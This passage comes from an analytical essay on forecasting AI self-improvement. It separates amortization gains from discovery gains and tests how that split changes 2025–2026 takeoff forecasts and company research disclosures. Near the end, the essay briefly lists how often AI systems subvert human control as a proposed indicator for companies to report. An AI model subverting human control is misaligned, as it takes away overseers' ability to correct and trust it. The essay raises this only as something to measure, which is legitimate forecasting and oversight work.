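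The equations also assume that amortization uses no computing power. But generating answers and training on them takes chips that the laboratory could use for experiments. A laboratory that tried to raise *a* could therefore slow its discoveries, and the best division of computing between amortization and experiments would depend on the size of the gap.

The model uses a single value of ρ for every skill. If ρ is 0.9 for proving theorems and 0.2 for choosing research projects, self-training will improve the first far more than the second. An average of 0.55 would describe neither skill, and the pace of research might depend mostly on the skill that improves less.

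Finally, the model allows discoveries to affect only q, although some of the most valuable ones may change ρ. A better network design can let a system absorb more of what its search finds, as the comparison of designs for AlphaGo Zero showed. With a tenfold initial gap, a discovery that raised ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the total gain from 100-fold to about 316-fold, even if it added nothing to q.

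## What the split changes in published forecasts

None of the main forecasts of automated AI research counts amortization and discovery gains separately. Each still relies on assumptions about how much past progress came from amortization and how long amortization can continue, but these assumptions enter at a different point in each forecast.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released a detailed forecasting model called *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a leading company's coding. In the second, it matches the company's best human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research and improves until it nears the limits of intelligence.

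The model measures progress as growth in effective compute, which combines amortization gains and discovery gains in one number. The December version used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would be able to do all the coding. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that a system completes at a fixed success rate, measured by how long they take a person.

Amortization can greatly lengthen this horizon. A system that gets each step right half of the time has an even chance of completing a one-step task. If training raises its success rate per step to 97%, it has an even chance on tasks of about 23 steps, and at 99%, about 69 steps. The horizon grows without limit as reliability approaches 100%, and none of this requires outside information.

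The split hardly changes the forecast for the first stage, coding. A company needs code that works and can test it, so it matters little which kind of gain lengthens the horizon.

Research taste is harder to assess. Experiment compute is limited in the model, so once AI writes all the code, writing it faster helps less and less, and progress depends mainly on how much the company learns from each experiment. An author at Redwood Research understands the model to imply that researchers would have to work about eight times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. The fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed shorter than the last. With the median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, but the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

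Taste involves both kinds of gain. A model trained on thousands of published comparisons to predict which method will win is amortizing old experiments. Better predictions also speed up discovery, because the company wastes fewer new experiments. The forecasters based their estimate of how quickly taste improves on how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on various measures. Skills that are easy to measure often have reliable verifiers, and amortization works best when verifiers are reliable. The estimate may therefore be too high for choices between unfamiliar methods, and correcting it would slow the second and third stages.

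The model also assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast a little, at least if synthetic data turns out to be hard to rely on.

### From April to November 2026

The forecasters revised their dates several times in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave less weight to time horizons and more to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the level needed for full automation at 20. Going from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 =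 19 takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

which again gives a date in the first half of 2028.

The same update made the forecast takeoff slower by simulating the training run a company needs before it can use its software improvements. Earlier versions in effect set this part of the generation time to zero. The correction applies to both kinds of gain, since a company has to train a model both to absorb a new discovery and to distil an old search.

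The November update was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would have been unsurprising, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AP (2026) reported the comparison as twice the pace of a year earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

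Several methods give similar dates. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, the milestone arrives in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from what Anthropic's staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup in November, gives a median of February 2027. That median moves later if the simulations must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because many of the simulations that reached 1.7 had been rising more steeply.

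The factor of 1.7 does not show how much of the speedup will last. Some of it could be a temporary boost from agents making easy improvements that people had never had time for, as in the apple-picking model. If half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale were temporary, the lasting factor would be √1.7, or about 1.3. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model of delayed feedback to argue more generally that fast growth does not prove a process is self-amplifying, because a large workforce or more computing power can also cause it. A self-amplifying process may also look like an ordinary acceleration at first.

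Outsiders cannot settle this from the published evidence. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well include details of which improvements came from AI and how researchers found them.

### Tenfold acceleration in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues turn estimates of r, the returns to research effort, into a timetable. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated these estimates for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1.

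Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Progress is ten times as fast when the doubling time has shrunk to a tenth of that, and adding up the doublings until then gives approximately

4.5 × (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

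Amortization could affect two of these numbers, one of which is the starting pace. The estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so distillation may have made it too short. If software really improves threefold a year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and tenfold acceleration takes about 29 months instead of 17. Progress still accelerates, because the starting pace does not affect r.

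The other number that changes is r, and a small correction to it has a large effect. If 20% of past growth in log software came from an old amortization gap that will not refill, r falls to 1.11. If λ stays at 1.40, the first doubling then takes 5.6 months and each later one takes 91% as long as the one before, so tenfold acceleration takes more than four and a half years. If this one-time share is above 28%, r falls below 1 and progress slows.

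However, the right correction to r may be small. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and much of the distillation. Gains from post-training cannot have inflated those estimates. Leaving them out could even make r too low, if companies can keep making such gains. Growing computing power and badly measured research labour probably cause larger errors. Ho and Whitfill, for example, approximated labour by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield.

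Amortization matters more for another of Chan and colleagues' claims, that the current pace of efficiency gains could multiply an automated workforce by 100 within months or years. They cite estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold increase would take between eight months and two years. But part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, and part probably comes from distillation, which can keep lowering prices only while the teacher models improve.

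### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff or computing power. Its authors, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, call this self-sustaining acceleration. They divide the feedback loop into three effects and multiply them. Progress accelerates if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

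For the return to research they use 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which an increase in training compute by a factor of e, about 2.7, has gone with a rise of about 6.5 points. They assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more compute. The middle effect must then be at least

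1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

so each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by 15%.

Cunningham and co-authors compare this with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Even if that figure is accurate, it amounts to ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the effect of each point has been rising.

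A fuller account of amortization would raise the threshold. If a small model matches last year's best with a third of the training computation, efficiency has tripled, but the top score on the index has not changed. Suppose 40% of measured growth in efficiency is of this kind. The return to research falls from 1 to 0.6, and each point must raise productivity by

1 / (0.6 × 6.5) ≈ 26%

In an appendix, the paper comes closer than any other forecast to making the split. It treats efficiency in running models and efficiency in training them as two sectors of research. Better models find cheaper ways to run models, which lets a company run more AI researchers, who then improve training. This second loop adds to the first, so the two together can cross the threshold when neither could alone. The formula also divides the second loop's contribution by one minus the strength with which research on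 running costs feeds itself. That factor works like 1/(1 − ρ) in the two-gain model. For example, if the main loop has a strength of 0.6, the second contributes 0.1 before this multiplication, and research on running costs feeds itself with a strength of 0.8, the total is

0.6 + 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.1

which is enough for acceleration. These numbers are only for illustration. The authors think the second loop is currently weak, because agents in the nanoGPT speedrun soon gained little from extra spending.

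The two sectors still don't match amortization gains and discovery gains, since a discovery can lower running costs and distillation can look like a gain in capability.

The paper gives two reasons why a "growth spurt" might end. One is that AI may speed up only part of the work. If two necessary processes cost the same and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, and even making that process free would only halve the total. The other is that there may be little room for improvement. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, and an amortization gap that does not refill would also limit further gains. The paper predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in running models more efficiently and getting more out of existing ones. Much of that work is amortization, so a disproportionate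 share of early speedups may come from gains that run out.

In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill say they do not find overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Help from other sectors

Software research might not have to sustain the acceleration by itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of feedback. Progress in one research sector speeds up others, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and a richer economy funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

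A two-sector example shows why the split matters less here. Let a be the strength with which software progress feeds itself and d the same for hardware. Let b and c be the strengths of the effects that each sector has on the other. If a and d are both below 1, the two sectors accelerate together when

b · c > (1 − a) · (1 − d)

Suppose a forecaster sets a at 1.2, then lowers it to 0.8 after removing one-time amortization gains. Software can no longer accelerate alone. But with d = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.3, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.10, so the two sectors still accelerate together. It would take a larger correction to change the conclusion of a forecast of this kind.

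The correction would still affect the timing. If software progress relies on hardware to keep accelerating, the process has to wait for new factories and would probably take years, so people would have more time to notice it.

### Slower, faster or much the same

The case for a slower takeoff starts with an acceleration that came before AI did much AI research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In the December 2025 report on the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo suggested that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing used for reinforcement learning and would have to slow down once it took up most of their training. If reinforcement learning was mainly bringing out abilities that pretraining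 had already provided, forecasters who extrapolate from 2024 onwards are extending a burst of amortization. Removing it would lower both the starting pace and r, and the remaining progress would depend on experiments that a laboratory can't scale up with fixed computing power.

The length of the burst weakens this argument. In August 2026 the AI Futures Model still assumed growth of 15 points a year on the index, and in November METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to solve problems that were out of the base model's reach, if developers keep supplying slightly harder ones. The gap that looked fixed in 2024 may instead keep reopening.

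The split could also imply a faster takeoff, because amortization frees resources for discovery. Suppose a laboratory uses 30% of its research computing to run AI researchers and 70% for experiments. If it distils those researchers into models that work equally well with a third of the computing, it can do the same work with 10% of its total. That leaves 90% for experiments, an increase of almost 30%. Reinforcement learning experiments would benefit further, since much of their computing goes into generating attempts, and more efficient models need less computing to generate them. Forecasts based only on training efficiency leave out both effects.

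But each repetition helps less. Cutting the cost of the AI researchers by another factor of three would raise the share for experiments only from 90% to about 97%.

The split might make no practical difference. If every discovery opens a new gap and laboratories close it at a steady pace, the two kinds of gain grow together, and a single measure of software is enough to predict the total correctly. Even if the old gap is closing, a short burst of progress might be enough to produce the systems that matter. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without any further acceleration, so a gap that lasts another year would hardly change their date. A 20% correction is also well within the uncertainty about r.

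This last argument is convincing for the next year or so, but less so after that. A superhuman AI researcher that arrives at the end of a burst would face slow and expensive experiments, while one that arrives with most of the gap still open could improve quickly on the same chips. The two cases could look identical on the day the system arrives. The split could therefore matter as much as any other unknown for forecasts of takeoff speed, though it has little effect on the arrival date.

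### What companies could measure

Some of the uncertainty comes from a lack of data that AI companies could collect. Five measurements would help separate amortization gains from discovery gains.

The simplest change is to calculate software progress both with and without distilled models, which look too efficient when the calculation leaves out the compute used to train their teacher models. Companies know which of their models were distilled, but outsiders often do not.

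Companies could also compare pass@k before and after reinforcement learning and report the share of problems that only the trained model solves. If that share fell from one generation of models to the next, the training would be adding fewer new capabilities.

A third measurement would be an experiment with repeated rounds. The company would freeze its data and training methods, train a model on the results of its own search, and then do the same with the improved model. If the first round cuts the cost of solving a set of problems fourfold and the second cuts it twofold, then in the two-gain model

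ρ = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5

and the total gain would eventually be 16-fold. This assumes that each round trains in nearly everything the search found. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. If the second round had cut the cost by a factor of 2.2, the predicted total would be about 25. Several more rounds would show whether ρ was falling. Repeating the whole experiment each year would show whether the initial gap was shrinking.

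The remaining two are how computing power is divided between experiments and AI researchers, and the generation time for each way of improving a model.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published data on their own research. The table compares these disclosures with the five measurements and with two sets of proposals for what companies should report.

| Measurement | OpenAI | Anthropic | Proposals |
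|---|---|---|---|
| Progress without distilled models | No | Not among its three measures | Both ask for efficiency data, without this distinction |
| Pass@k before and after training | No | Not among its three measures | No |
| Repeated rounds without new data | No | Not among its three measures | No |
| Computing for experiments and for AI researchers | Agent use, but no division of computing | Computing allocation is one of the three | Both ask for it |
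| Generation time | No | Not among its three measures | Chan and colleagues ask how far training runs and experiments limit progress |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detail on how researchers work. By mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday by a person. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, a sign of faster discovery. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so it is unclear how many of the extra experiments were due to AI.

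The report also shows that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of agents' output, and that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that the least automatable tasks will become the main bottlenecks, and that computing power may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

Anthropic chose three measures: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing. Using the first, it found that Claude led 26% of research work in August. That figure describes who did the work but doesn't show whether the work was training known solutions into a model or finding new ones.

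Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardized reports on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, and how fast algorithms are improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks for much of the same data, along with data on the computing used for post-training and the returns to spending on agents, on people and on both together. It reports finding no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. Other proposed indicators include how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert human control.

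Better measurements would also let forecasters rely less on surveys like the one behind Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the survey's sample size and wording, and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them.

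A company can publish most of these measurements without explaining how it trained its model. For example, it can report the share of problems that only the trained model solves, or the ratio between two rounds of gains. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could use internal records to check such figures, including how much of the company's progress came from distilled models.
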